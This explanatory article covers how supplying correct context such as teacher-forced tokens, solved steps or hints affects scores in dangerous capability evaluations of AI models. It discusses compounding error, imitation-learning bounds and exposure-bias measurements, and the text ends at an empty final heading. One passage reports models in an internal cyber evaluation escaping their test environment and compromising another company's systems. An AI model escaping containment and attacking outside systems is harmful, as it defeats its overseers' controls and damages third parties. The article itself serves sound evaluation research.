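# Ground-Truth Context and Unaided Performance in Dangerous Capability Evaluations

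## What does it mean to test a model on ground-truth context?

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could lead to serious harm, such as breaking into a computer network or guiding someone through making a pathogen. AI companies, government institutes and outside researchers run these evaluations, often before a company releases a model. In some evaluations the model works unaided, with only the goal and the tools. In others the evaluators give it ground-truth context, which is correct material that replaces what the model would have produced itself: the true opening of a text, a solved earlier step, a hint, or an expert's protocol. A model may do much better with this material than it would unaided, or it may do worse if the material pushes it toward an approach it would not have taken. The score is therefore not a direct measure of what the model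 could do on its own.

### What the evaluations are for

In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, Carter Musheno of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, calls a capability dangerous when it "materially weakens a constraint in a credible pathway to harm". On that view, an evaluation has to specify a harmful outcome, an actor who might seek it and the resources this actor already has, and then measure how much closer the model brings the actor to that outcome. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists the usual subjects: cyber, chemical, biological and nuclear knowledge, psychological manipulation, AI research, and autonomy. It also distinguishes capability, the only concern here, from propensity, which is how likely a system is to use what it can do.

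*FUSE* (2026), a proposed framework for such tests, traces this short line of work from Shevlane and colleagues, who set out a general scheme for evaluating extreme risks, to Phuong and colleagues, who turned the scheme into tests of cyber skills, self-proliferation (a model's ability to spread and sustain copies of itself) and reasoning about itself. The evaluation group METR has models carry out realistic tasks autonomously. Companies now also rely on outside testers. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock and Casper (2026) warn that these testers often get limited access, information and time.

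Running the whole task and counting successes may reveal little, because full successes can be rare. Suppose a model completes a task in one attempt out of 200. An evaluator who runs 20 attempts will see no successes about 90% of the time, which is the same result as for a model that can never complete the task. Evaluators who supply a correct early step can at least find out whether the model manages the later ones.

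Complete runs are also expensive, and some are not feasible. A cyber task may take a model hours. In biology, the last steps need a laboratory, materials and skilled people, and CSIS points out that a good written protocol is not the same as finished laboratory work. Musheno adds that safe tests cannot perfectly reproduce classified networks or advanced laboratories, and that evaluators should not try to make them do so after recent containment failures. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cyber evaluation had escaped their isolated test environment and compromised systems at another AI company, Hugging Face. Those models carried out much of a long attack by themselves, which also shows that full success is no longer rare in every area.

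The remaining reason is that these tests can give early warning. If a model can do nine of ten steps once somebody has solved the other one, its developer learns that only one gap is left, possibly well before any model closes it. A count of full successes would stay at zero until then. Some evaluators score milestones, which are predefined intermediate goals, for the same reason.

### How a language model produces text

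The effect of ground-truth context is easiest to see when a model writes a single sentence. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. Strictly, the model predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. In the textbook's example, a simplified model with four candidates is given the text "So long and thanks for" and assigns 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that".

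To turn predictions into text, a program picks one token, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again. The same textbook's chapter *Large Language Models* describes two basic ways of picking. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token, so the example continues with "all" every time. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so "all" comes up 44% of the time and "the" 33%. Most systems sample, usually after a setting called temperature has sharpened or flattened the probabilities. Either way, each chosen token becomes part of the input for the next prediction, even if it was a bad choice.

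### Teacher forcing and free running

During training, by contrast, a model never has to continue from its own mistakes. Jurafsky and Martin compare training to a guessing game named after Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. One player picks a passage and the other guesses it word by word. After a wrong guess, the guesser hears the right word, writes it down, and goes on from there. Pretraining, the first and largest stage of a language model's training, amounts to playing this game over billions of tokens, with the model's weights adjusted slightly after its errors.

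Testing a model on ground-truth context means having it predict each next piece of a sequence from the correct preceding pieces. This is called teacher forcing. The name comes from work on recurrent neural networks, an older design that reads a sequence one item at a time and carries an internal state from each step to the next. Jurafsky and Martin explain that the training procedure for such a network ignores whatever word the model predicted at one position and feeds in the true word before the model predicts the next one.

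Researchers usually credit teacher forcing to Williams and Zipser (1989), in *A Learning Algorithm for Continually Running Fully Recurrent Neural Networks*. But in a passage reproduced by the tutorial site Machine Learning Mastery, Williams and Zipser describe replacing a unit's actual output with the "teacher signal" and say that people already did this frequently. The term also appeared in print slightly earlier, when Pearlmutter (1988), in *Learning State Space Trajectories in Recurrent Neural Networks*, listed teacher forcing among several elaborations of a training method.

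In free running, unlike teacher forcing, the model continues from its own earlier output, including any mistakes. Every chatbot reply is free running, because there is no true text to supply. *Professor Forcing* (Lamb, Goyal and colleagues, 2016) compares the two modes and gives the standard explanation of why they differ. Small prediction errors enter the text that the network conditions on, and that text drifts away from anything the network saw in training. The paper also reports that, by the 500th step, a speech-synthesis network's internal states in free running lay in a clearly different region from its states under teacher forcing. *ACTUAL* (Goyal, Ke and colleagues, 2017) adds that a network that predicted every next step perfectly would behave identically in both modes, so the gap exists because real networks are imperfect. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias.

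Unlike those networks, current models go through reinforcement learning after pretraining, in which the model produces whole outputs and a reward function scores them. Amo Alonso and Pavone (2026) note in *Controllable AI* that training at this stage uses the model's own outputs. Current models have therefore had a good deal of practice at free running, so the gap that Lamb and colleagues saw in 2016 may not be the same size in them.

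### Tokens, steps and help

Evaluators supply truth at three levels, and the word "forcing" fits them unequally well.

At the token level, the evaluator takes a known correct text, gives the model the true tokens up to some point, and records the probability it assigns to the true next token. The evaluator then adds that true token to the context and repeats the process for the next one. With modern models, this takes little compute. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, describe how an evaluator joins the question and the reference answer into one input and gets predictions for all the answer's tokens in a single pass through the model. Free generation takes one pass per token.

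A completed step is a much larger unit. When a model works as an agent, it writes a command, an outside system carries it out, and the result comes back as new input. Amo Alonso and Pavone treat this as an outer loop around the inner loop that produces tokens. Each turn of the outer loop is an action in the world and requires a whole run of the inner loop. An evaluator who supplies a completed step does one outer turn for the model. For example, the model might start on a network where someone has already obtained the first password, or with the correct answer to part one of a calculation when part two depends on it. The model is still free running within its own step, so its errors there can pile up as usual, but the evaluator has removed the damage that earlier steps could have done.

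Help leaves all the steps to the model. A hint about where to look, a list of subtasks in the right order or an expert's document changes what the model has to work with, but the model still writes every token and takes every action, and it can misread the hint or ignore it. How much truth this amounts to varies enormously, from a nudge to a complete recipe. (Some trials turn the arrangement round and have the model help a person. Those measure uplift, which is how much better people do with the model than with the resources they would otherwise have.)

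Strictly, "teacher forcing" means only supplying the model with correct tokens. People extend the term by analogy to supplying steps and help, because in each case someone gives the model something correct in place of part of what it would have had to get right itself. The analogy works well for a chain of solved steps but less well for a hint. It is also imperfect because a reference text has exactly one correct next token at each position, while a real task usually has several good approaches, and a supplied step commits the model to one of them.

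### Accuracy and probability under teacher forcing

Even at the level of tokens, people use one phrase for two quantities that can lie far apart. Teacher-forced accuracy is the share of positions at which the correct token is the model's likeliest token, given the truth so far. Teacher-forced probability is the product of the probabilities that the model gives to the correct tokens. For a question $x$ and a correct answer made of tokens $y_1$ to $y_T$, it is

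$$P(y_1,\dots,y_T \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(y_t \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}).$$

Take an answer of three tokens. Given the truth so far, the model assigns these probabilities:

| Position | Correct token | Likeliest wrong token | Counts as accurate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | at most 0.1 | yes |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | no |
| 3 | 0.9 | at most 0.1 | yes |

The accuracy is 2/3, yet greedy decoding never produces the answer. It gets the first token right but the second wrong, because the wrong token has probability 0.5 and the correct one has 0.4. The third position counts as accurate only because the evaluator put the correct second token back before testing it. Sampling produces the whole answer with probability 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.324, or about 32% of the time. Someone who can recognise the right answer and draws ten samples will find it among them 98% of the time.

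So the same model scores 67%, 0%, 32% or 98% on the same answer. The 32% is a product of teacher-forced probabilities, but it is also exactly the probability that the model generates the whole correct answer when running freely. When a model samples the correct answer from start to finish, the text before each token is the correct text, so the probabilities along that path are the ones the evaluator measured. Teacher forcing therefore does not inflate this product, but it does inflate an average over positions, which counts a late success even where the model would not have reached that point. This match holds only for one exact string sampled at unaltered probabilities, and it does not describe what happens after the model leaves that string.

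Liu and colleagues show how misleading both kinds of score can be on real questions. They gave 2,000 factual questions to Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small open model, and had a second model judge whether its free answers agreed with the reference answers. About a third did. On that third, the teacher-forced accuracy was 40.6%, but the model generated the exact reference string only 0.5% of the time. The 0.5% is far too low, because exact matching counts "MIT" as wrong when the reference is "Massachusetts Institute of Technology", and the second model had judged all of these answers to agree in substance. On the other two thirds, where the free answers disagreed with the reference, the teacher-forced accuracy was still 37.6%. It was barely lower because the evaluator had supplied part of the answer. Given "Massachusetts", a model can easily guess "Institute of Technology" whatever the question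 was.

### Overstating and understating

The natural baseline for both words is the end-to-end success rate, the share of complete attempts that reach the goal. A test with ground-truth context overstates unaided capability if its score, read as a success rate, is higher than the end-to-end rate of the same model working unaided on the same task. It understates unaided capability if its score is lower. In the three-token example, the accuracy of 2/3 is an overstatement under both greedy decoding, where the true rate is zero, and single sampling, where it is 32%. The 32% would itself be an understatement if the token with probability 0.5 had begun a different but equally correct wording, because the model would then reach a right answer more often than the reference string alone suggests.

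The comparison is reliable only if the end-to-end rate is measured well. That rate depends on the model's tools, the number of attempts it gets, and elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out its best performance. Charnock and Casper argue that fuller access for outside evaluators can reduce false negatives, where a test misses a capability the model has. A hurried unaided run can produce a false negative, and a score with supplied context may then exceed the measured end-to-end rate but not what the model could do unaided under more careful testing.

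## Must small errors at each step add up to failure on a long task?

Suppose an evaluator supplies the correct earlier steps of a 100-step task and finds that a model gets the next step right 99% of the time. The evaluator can't tell from that figure alone how well the model would do if it had to continue from its own earlier steps. It might get one of the 100 steps wrong or more than a third of them, depending mainly on what happens after a mistake. Researchers in imitation learning, who train programs to copy an expert, worked out much of the mathematics of this problem using driving and video games, and their results apply almost unchanged to language models.

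### Learning from an expert's states

An imitation learner gets records of the states an expert was in, such as positions on the road, and the action the expert took in each, such as a turn of the wheel. Each action led to the next state. The learner must produce a policy, a rule that picks an action in every state. The simplest method is behavior cloning, which treats the records as ordinary training examples, with the state as the input and the expert's action as the correct output.

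The examples cover only states the expert reached. A good driver rarely ends up with two wheels on the verge, so the records contain little about how to get back from there. The learner is less skilled and will sooner or later end up there. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, pointed out that this breaks a standard assumption of machine learning, that test examples come from the same source as training examples. Here the learner's own choices determine what it sees next.

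Text generation is a special case of imitation learning. In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) treat the text so far as the state, the next token as the action, and the environment as doing nothing except adding that token to the text. The expert is whoever wrote the training text, and ordinary next-token training is behavior cloning. A learner's error rate on the expert's states therefore corresponds to a teacher-forced error rate, since the expert wrote everything before each step.

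### Why the loss can grow with the square of the horizon

Call this error rate $\varepsilon$ and the horizon $T$, and let each step cost between 0 and 1. Until its first mistake, the learner has done exactly what the expert would have done, so it is still in the expert's states and $\varepsilon$ still applies. The chance that it makes any mistake at all is then at most $T\varepsilon$. After the mistake it may be somewhere the expert never went, where $\varepsilon$ says nothing about it, and in the worst case it gets every remaining step wrong. That costs at most $T$. Multiplying the two gives Ross and Bagnell's bound,

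$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon,$$

where $J(\hat\pi)$ is the learner's expected total cost and $J(\pi^*)$ the expert's. This quadratic growth is what people in the field mean by compounding error.

Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, write the same reasoning as a sum. If the error rate is the same at every step, the first mistake comes at step $t$ with probability $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}$. A learner that is lost from then on loses $T-t+1$ steps, so its expected loss is

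$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}(T-t+1).$$

With an error rate of 1%, the sum comes to about 37 steps out of 100. A learner that recovers at once loses only the steps it gets wrong, which is 100 × 0.01 = 1 step on average.

| 1% error rate | 100 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of no error at all | 37% | 13% |
| Average loss, never recovers | 37 steps | 114 steps |
| Average loss, recovers at once | 1 step | 2 steps |

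(The two 37s are a coincidence of choosing 1% and 100.) Both learners have the same chance of a perfect run and would get the same score from an evaluator who supplied the correct earlier steps. Yet one loses 37 times as much as the other, and doubling the length of the task triples the worse learner's loss. Ross and Bagnell's bound gives 10,000 × 0.01 = 100 steps, which is uninformative because a learner can't lose more than 100.

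Is the worst case real? Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite an example by Kääriäinen from 2006 in which a program learns a sequence by teacher forcing and then has to run freely. The expected number of mistakes is

$$\frac{T}{2}-\frac{1-(1-2\varepsilon)^{T+1}}{4\varepsilon}+\frac12,$$

or about 29 for our 1% and 100 steps. This is the number one gets if each slip turns all later predictions from right to wrong until another slip happens to turn them back. For small $\varepsilon$ it grows with the square of $T$, as the bound permits.

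Ross and Bagnell built an example in which a learner with error rate $\varepsilon$ suffers the full quadratic loss. But Rajaraman and colleagues found that behavior cloning has no loss on that example after seeing a single demonstration. The bound describes how much harm a given error rate could do, not what error rate training will produce.

### DAgger and recoverability

One remedy is to show the learner what to do after its own mistakes, as in DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), a method proposed by Ross, Gordon and Bagnell. It starts like behavior cloning, with a policy trained on the expert's demonstrations. The learner then runs that policy, and the expert supplies the correct action for each state it reaches, including those its mistakes lead to. These new pairs are added to the dataset, the learner trains again on all of the data, and the cycle repeats. In early rounds the expert may take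 some of the actions, since a poor first policy would otherwise spend time in states that a better one never visits. The method returns the policy that performs best in validation.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on steering in a kart-racing game, with a human as the expert, and on Super Mario Bros., with a near-optimal planning program as the expert. DAgger beat the earlier methods in both games.

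The benefit depends on recoverability. Let $u$ be the largest extra cost that one wrong step can cause if the expert takes over straight afterwards. Now imagine the learner doing the whole task, then a version in which the expert does the last step, then one in which the expert does the last two, and so on until the expert does everything. Each version differs from its neighbour in a single choice, with expert play after it. The difference in cost is therefore at most $u$ times the chance that learner and expert disagree about that choice. There are $T$ such differences, and adding them up gives

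$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\varepsilon.$$

If a wrong step takes at most five steps to correct, a 1% error rate over 100 steps adds at most five steps on average. If a wrong step can ruin everything after it, $u$ is about $T$ and the bound is quadratic again, so DAgger gives no improvement.

The size of $u$ depends on the task. An agent that mistypes a command and gets an error message can type it again, which takes one extra step. An agent that deletes the only copy of a file it needs cannot complete the rest of the task, and neither could an expert who took over at that point.

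But $\varepsilon$ also means different things in the two bounds. In the quadratic bound it is the error rate on the expert's states, while in the linear bound it is the error rate on the states the learner itself reaches. A forgiving task makes recovery possible, but the learner must still act well after its own mistakes. A test that supplies the correct earlier steps never puts the model in that position, so it cannot measure the error rate used in the linear bound. A model that is right 99% of the time on the expert's path may be right 99% or 10% of the time off it.

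### What training on whole demonstrations delivers

Ross and Bagnell take the error rate as given. In 2024 Dylan Foster, Adam Block and Dipendra Misra asked instead how well a learner does after training on a given number of demonstrations, and their answer was much milder. Rohatgi and colleagues restate the main theorem. The learner has a class $\Pi$ of policies to choose from and picks the one that gives $N$ expert demonstrations the highest total log-probability. This is the log loss used in training language models. Since the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, adding up scores for single steps amounts to maximising the probability of entire demonstrations. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the chosen policy then satisfies

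$$D_H^2(\mathbb{P}^{\hat\pi},\mathbb{P}^{\pi^*}) \le \frac{2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{N}.$$

The left side is the squared Hellinger distance, which measures how far the distribution of the learner's whole sequences is from the expert's. The horizon does not appear on the right side.

If the total reward for a sequence lies between 0 and 1, the learner's expected reward falls short of the expert's by at most the distance $D_H$, the square root of that quantity. This holds even for a stochastic expert, who may act differently on two visits to the same state, as any writer does. Quadrupling the number of demonstrations halves this bound. An expert who always acts the same way in the same state is easier to copy, because the squared distance then limits the chance that the learner ever departs from the expert. In that case, quadrupling the demonstrations cuts the bound to a quarter.

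The theorem does not contradict the quadratic bound, because Ross and Bagnell keep the error rate per step fixed as the task gets longer, while Foster and co-authors keep the number of demonstrations fixed. A demonstration of 200 steps contains twice as many examples as one of 100. If the learner uses the same parameters at every step, it can learn from all of these examples, and its error rate per step can roughly halve when the number of steps doubles.

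The answer depends on whether the total reward is bounded and whether the policy shares parameters across steps. If each step can earn up to 1, the total can reach $T$, and the possible shortfall grows in proportion to the horizon. If each step also has a separate policy, $\log|\Pi|$ grows in proportion to $T$ as well, and the shortfall again grows quadratically. Rajaraman and colleagues proved that this quadratic growth is unavoidable when the learner knows nothing about states it has not visited. In that setting, even a learner that can question the expert as it goes, as DAgger does, cannot beat behavior cloning in the worst case.

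In experiments on simulated robot control and an Atari game, Foster and co-authors found that the shortfall did not grow as the task got longer, and on the Atari game it shrank slightly. Their language result was more mixed, which is consistent with the theory because longer sequences may require a more complex policy.

The theorem gives evaluators a reason to expect low error rates on long tasks that resemble the demonstrations, but not to discount a measured error rate. If a finished model errs at 1% of steps on a 100-step task and cannot recover, it still loses about 37 steps on average.

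### When the model cannot match the expert

The theorem also assumes that the expert's policy is among those the learner can choose. This is doubtful for language, because no model of limited size reproduces the distribution of all text on the internet, and a small model trained to copy a large one may lack the capacity to do so. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) also reports measurements showing that errors accumulate in text generators in the way the theorem rules out. Rohatgi and colleagues therefore studied misspecification, where no available policy matches the expert exactly.

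They found that the error can again grow with the length of the task. In some problems with $T$ steps, the best available policy is at squared distance $\varepsilon^2$ from the expert, but log-loss training picks one whose squared distance is on the order of $\varepsilon^2T$, up to the maximum possible distance. If the best policy is at 0.0001 and the task has 1,000 steps, training could end up around 0.1, to within a constant factor. This can happen, for example, because log loss heavily penalizes a policy for giving almost no probability to something the expert does. A policy that is excellent except on a few rare sequences can incur such a large penalty on those that training selects one that is slightly wrong everywhere.

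In principle, a better training method could avoid this. A statistical procedure called the ρ-estimator keeps the learner within a constant factor of the best available policy at any horizon, but it compares whole sequences across pairs of policies and is impractical to compute. Rohatgi and colleagues also proved that for any method that adds up losses token by token, this factor must grow in proportion to the horizon on some problems. For a simplified family of language models, they showed under a standard cryptographic assumption that no efficient algorithm can do very much better.

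The paper acknowledges a weakness in the proof about token-by-token methods. The proof uses a problem in which the best policy's squared distance from the expert is only $2^{-T}$. At 100 steps that is less than one part in $10^{30}$, and even a hundred times as much is negligible. The result for ordinary log loss does not depend on such tiny numbers and is more worrying. Neither result covers a model later trained with reinforcement learning on its own outputs, as current models are.

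### The argument that success must decay exponentially

A blunter argument is far better known than any of these theorems. In *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, LeCun (2024) called language models that write one token after another "doomed". He argued that if each token has a probability $e$ of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, an answer of $n$ tokens is correct with probability $(1-e)^n$, which shrinks exponentially as $n$ grows. He said this could not be fixed without a major redesign. When he repeated the argument at New York University in 2025, his slide included the words "assuming independence of errors", according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

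The algebra is correct. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, calculates that the chance of a correct answer halves about every 70 tokens if the per-token error rate $e$ is 1%, and about every 700 if it is 0.1%. For a 50% chance of completing 100,000 tokens without an error, $e$ would have to be about 7 in a million. The long attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 would have been almost impossible with $e$ at 1% or 0.1%, so for some long tasks either $e$ is already tiny or the formula does not apply.

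Miranda lists three assumptions behind the argument that small errors add up to failure: the error rate is the same at every position, errors are independent, and no error is ever repaired. Independence matters when $e$ is an average over many tasks. Suppose a model never errs on half of its 100-step tasks and errs at 2% of steps on the rest. Its average error rate is 1%, but because the errors are concentrated in half of the tasks, it completes 57% of all tasks without error, rather than the 37% expected if errors were independent.

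The assumption of no recovery matters more. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) restates the argument for a question with a single correct response and an error rate measured given the correct response so far. In that form, the argument doesn't require errors to be independent, because the product of the teacher-forced probabilities is the chance of an exact match, and one mistake counts as failure whatever follows it. This is usually too strict for a real task, where many departures from a reference text are harmless and others can be corrected. LeCun's $e$ covers only departures from which no correct answer can follow, so replacing it with an ordinary teacher-forced error rate predicts far too much failure.

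Some recent theory still assumes that a model cannot recover from its errors. The conclusions of *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) about long outputs, for example, hold only where later tokens never undo an earlier error. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) offers a rough model in which earlier errors make later ones more likely. A step that fails 1% of the time after correct steps fails more often after the LLM's own steps, by an amount that depends on a coefficient for how strongly errors carry over. With a coefficient of 0.05, the failure rate at step 50 would be about 11%. Nobody has fitted the coefficient to data, and the paper presents the model only as an intuition.

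If a model can recover from errors, its chance of being on track doesn't have to fall toward zero as the task gets longer. Miranda proposes comparing the exponential formula with a process that moves between two conditions, on track and off track. With a 1% chance of going off track at each step and a 10% chance of coming back, the process will be on track about 91% of the time however long it runs. Recovery might come from a proof checker that rejects a bad step and lets the model try again. Experiments would have to show which process fits real systems better, and Miranda's post describes the test but reports no results.

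Commenters on the forum LessWrong had argued about the same point in *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed*. One replied to LeCun that a model reasoning step by step can write down a wrong answer, notice it and correct it, so the probability of error can fall as the text gets longer. Another answered that a deeper worry remained, because a long text takes the model ever further from anything in its training data, which is the behavior cloning problem again. The same commenter added that the internet is full of small grammatical slips followed by good text, so models have had ample opportunity to learn to carry on after one, whereas published scientific papers seldom show the wrong turns that came before them. On this view, a model learns to recover from the kinds of mistakes that people have left records of recovering from. DAgger deliberately supplies much the same kind of record.

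Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, dispute the assumption that every token has the same error rate. They distinguish a few key tokens, such as factual claims and logical turns, from the many others that grammar and context make easy to predict. Success then depends on the number of key tokens, $k$, and hardly at all on the total. They cite a measurement that about 9% of tokens in natural text depend on distant context. If 9 of 100 tokens are key, each with a 1% error rate, and the rest have no errors, the chance of success is 91%, compared with 37% if all 100 had a 1% error rate.

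However, decay is slower than exponential only if $k$ grows more slowly than the length of the text. If key tokens remain a steady 9% of the text, decay is still exponential, though at a lower rate, and a text eleven times as long is back at 37%. Arbuzov and colleagues hypothesize this slower growth, and say that nobody has yet measured the number of key tokens and both error rates together on one benchmark.

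Bachmann and Nagarajan accept that a model might check its work and backtrack, and they think the debate about compounding errors has drawn attention away from a different failure. They tested models on a map where several paths lead out from one starting point and only one reaches the goal. The model is given the whole map and must write out the right path. During teacher-forced training it is also given the correct path up to the current point, so from the second stop onward it only has to look up the next stop. It learns this shortcut and never learns to choose the first stop, which is the only step that requires looking ahead. Both kinds of network they trained failed, although the task is easy to solve by tracing the path back from the goal.

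Suppose there are five paths of five stops each, and a model guesses the first stop but looks up the rest perfectly. Under teacher forcing, it gets 84% of the stops right. Unaided, it reaches the goal 20% of the time, well below the 42% that $(1-e)^n$ would predict for an average error rate $e$ of 16% over $n = 5$ steps. Errors do not compound here, because the model fails only at the first step. Teacher forcing hides this failure by giving the model the correct first stop even when it guessed wrong.

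## How far apart are the two modes when the same model is measured both ways?

Bachmann and Nagarajan designed their map puzzle so that a model would look competent under teacher forcing and fail when it ran freely. On ordinary tasks, the gap between the two modes has to be measured. The cleanest studies give the same model correct text before its next step in one condition and its own text in the other, and change nothing else. They report gaps from about 1% to nearly the whole score, depending mostly on how long the model has been running and what the evaluator counts as success.

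### Exposure bias in older text generators

Researchers blamed exposure bias for repetitive and rambling text long before they measured it. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* measured its effect on the smallest version of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. For each of 20,000 Wikipedia passages, the model read the first 50 tokens and continued the text up to a length of 512 tokens. A second copy of GPT-2, with extra training on Wikipedia, served as the expert. At each token, the researchers compared the two models' probabilities and recorded a loss, which is zero if the models agree.

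Let $\epsilon_{\le l}$ be the average loss per token over the first $l$ tokens when the preceding text is true, and $R_{\le l}$ the total loss when the preceding text is the model's own. The measure of accumulated error is

$$\text{AccErr}(l) = \frac{R_{\le l}}{\epsilon_{\le l}}.$$

If mistakes did not raise the loss on later tokens, this ratio would equal $l$, because the loss per token would be the same as under teacher forcing. Instead, it grew almost with the square of $l$. With greedy decoding, the total loss was 61% higher than predicted from the teacher-forced loss, or over 70% higher according to a figure caption in the same paper. This is far below the quadratic bound for behavior cloning, which would have allowed a total several hundred times as large as the prediction.

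The excess depended heavily on how the program picked tokens. It was 70% with beam search, which follows several candidate continuations at once and returns the most likely one, 39% with ordinary sampling, and 25% with sampling at a raised temperature. All of these runs used the same model and therefore had the same teacher-forced loss, so that loss could not have been used to predict which excess to expect.

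Perplexity, the standard score for language models, is also a weak guide to free-running performance. It is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among, and evaluators calculate it from the average loss on true text. Its logarithm had a correlation of 0.9997 with the teacher-forced loss per token, but only 0.40 with the loss per token in free running. GPT-2 had a fairly low perplexity on Wikipedia text, but when it continued a passage about a naval blockade with greedy decoding, it repeated the same sentence over and over. About 90% of the four-token sequences in its greedily decoded text were repeats, compared with 19% under ordinary sampling and 3% in human writing.

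The earlier *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation* (2019) found only a small gap. He, Zhang and colleagues trained a model on Wikipedia articles and had it write 20 tokens after an opening from a real article or one the model had written itself. If exposure bias were serious, the text after a real opening should have been much better. On automatic scores it was better by about 1% at most, and the advantage was no larger after 60-token openings than after 20-token ones. Human raters scored the text from 0 to 5. Quality averaged 3.61 after 60 real tokens and 3.59 after 60 of the model's own, while consistency with the opening averaged 3.93 and 3.80.

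He and colleagues then scrambled the word order of real openings. The next 20 tokens the model wrote were noticeably worse, and one common score was 6% to 10% higher when the opening was left intact. The difference shrank as the model kept writing. The paper's later title, *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery*, refers to the explanation they favored, that a model drifts back toward normal text after a disturbance.

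The two studies disagree less than they seem to. He and colleagues mostly used openings of 60 tokens or fewer, with ordinary sampling. For GPT-2, ordinary sampling led to a 39% excess, which grew roughly in proportion to length. If the 39% applies to completions of about 500 tokens, the excess would have been only about 5% after 60. The studies also used different measures. He and colleagues mainly scored how well the text read, and they acknowledge that a model choosing each word without regard to the words before it would pass their test easily. The GPT-2 study penalized any departure from the expert's probabilities, but its expert was a small language model, whose probabilities for strange text are hard to trust.

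In *Generalization in Generation*, Schmidt (2019) argued that the debate over exposure bias depends on the standard used to judge a model, which is usually left unstated. Supplying true text during training follows directly from maximizing the probability of the training data, and a model with enough capacity could match that data perfectly without ever practising on its own output. Schmidt saw exposure bias as a failure to generalize, judged by some standard other than probability.

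If so, better training examples might close the gap even when training still uses teacher forcing. *Looking beyond the next token* (Thankaraj, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tried this on the map puzzle. On maps with 20 paths, models with ordinary training found the right path 5% of the time, no better than guessing. Other models were trained on examples in which a later stretch of the route appeared before the first stop. Running freely, these models solved every short map. On longer maps with two paths, they still did no better than guessing unless they first wrote down a later stretch of the route themselves. When they did, they succeeded 91% of the time.

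None of these percentages applies to current models, which are far larger and have practised on their own output.

### A model's own errors in its context

More recently, *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) looked at steps instead of tokens, using a task in which any single step should be easy. The model gets a dictionary that maps five-letter words to numbers between −99 and 99. Each turn, it is given one word and adds that word's number to a running total. The evaluators supply both the knowledge and the plan, so the model only has to execute.

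All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best of them in this part of the study, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without a mistake. A model with a steady accuracy of 99% per turn would have taken 69 turns to fall below 50%. Accuracy on individual turns dropped as the task went on, even though the researchers counted a turn as correct whenever the model added correctly to its previous total, whether or not that total was right.

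To find out why, Sinha and colleagues filled the earlier turns with answers containing a chosen share of errors, then tested the model at turn 100. Even with no errors in the history, which is ground-truth context at the level of steps, accuracy was lower than on the first turn, so the length of the context did some harm by itself. Accuracy fell further as they added more errors, an effect they call self-conditioning. They suggest this happens because a model trained to produce likely continuations tends to continue a history full of mistakes with more mistakes.

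Increasing model size helped with long histories but not with errors in them. Models with over 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was error-free, but their accuracy still fell as the share of errors rose. Among models that answer without reasoning first, a test with correct history therefore overstates unaided performance most for those that score highest on it.

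Sinha and colleagues also looked for the pattern in more realistic tasks, by reading other researchers' notes on failed agent runs. They estimated that the cause resembled self-conditioning in about 48% of failures in ALFWorld (household tasks in a text-based world), 33% in WebShop (a simulated shopping site), and 20% in GAIA (questions for general assistants). They acknowledge that judging which steps in such runs are correct is subjective.

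Wang, An and colleagues (2026), in *The Cost of Failure*, tested the effect of failures directly in ALFWorld. Qwen3-8B succeeded in 40.1% of runs that contained no failed actions, but in only 6.7% of runs where failed actions and their error messages made up at least 40% of the text. That comparison can't show that the failures lowered the success rate, because difficult tasks also lead to more errors. So the researchers paused runs partway and inserted failed actions that had changed nothing in the household. The agent then continued from the same state with the same number of actions left. For comparison, they inserted neutral turns of the same length. The table gives the change in success rate, in percentage points, for insertions at two stages of a run.

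| Turns inserted | Failed actions | Neutral turns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4.3 to −4.7 | −0.9 to −2.3 |
| 2 | −5.7 to −6.0 | −3.0 to −3.8 |
| 3 | −8.2 to −8.8 | −5.6 to −5.9 |

Much of the harm came from the extra text. Inserting three failures lowered success by 1.9 to 3.8 points more than inserting neutral turns did, a small part of the 33-point difference between clean runs and the most error-filled ones. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the worst of those runs contained far more than three failures. Deleting one failed turn raised success by 2.0 to 2.5 points, and deleting two raised it by 13.6 to 20.0, but these figures come from different sets of runs, and deletion also shortens the context.

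### Correct history, uncorrected world

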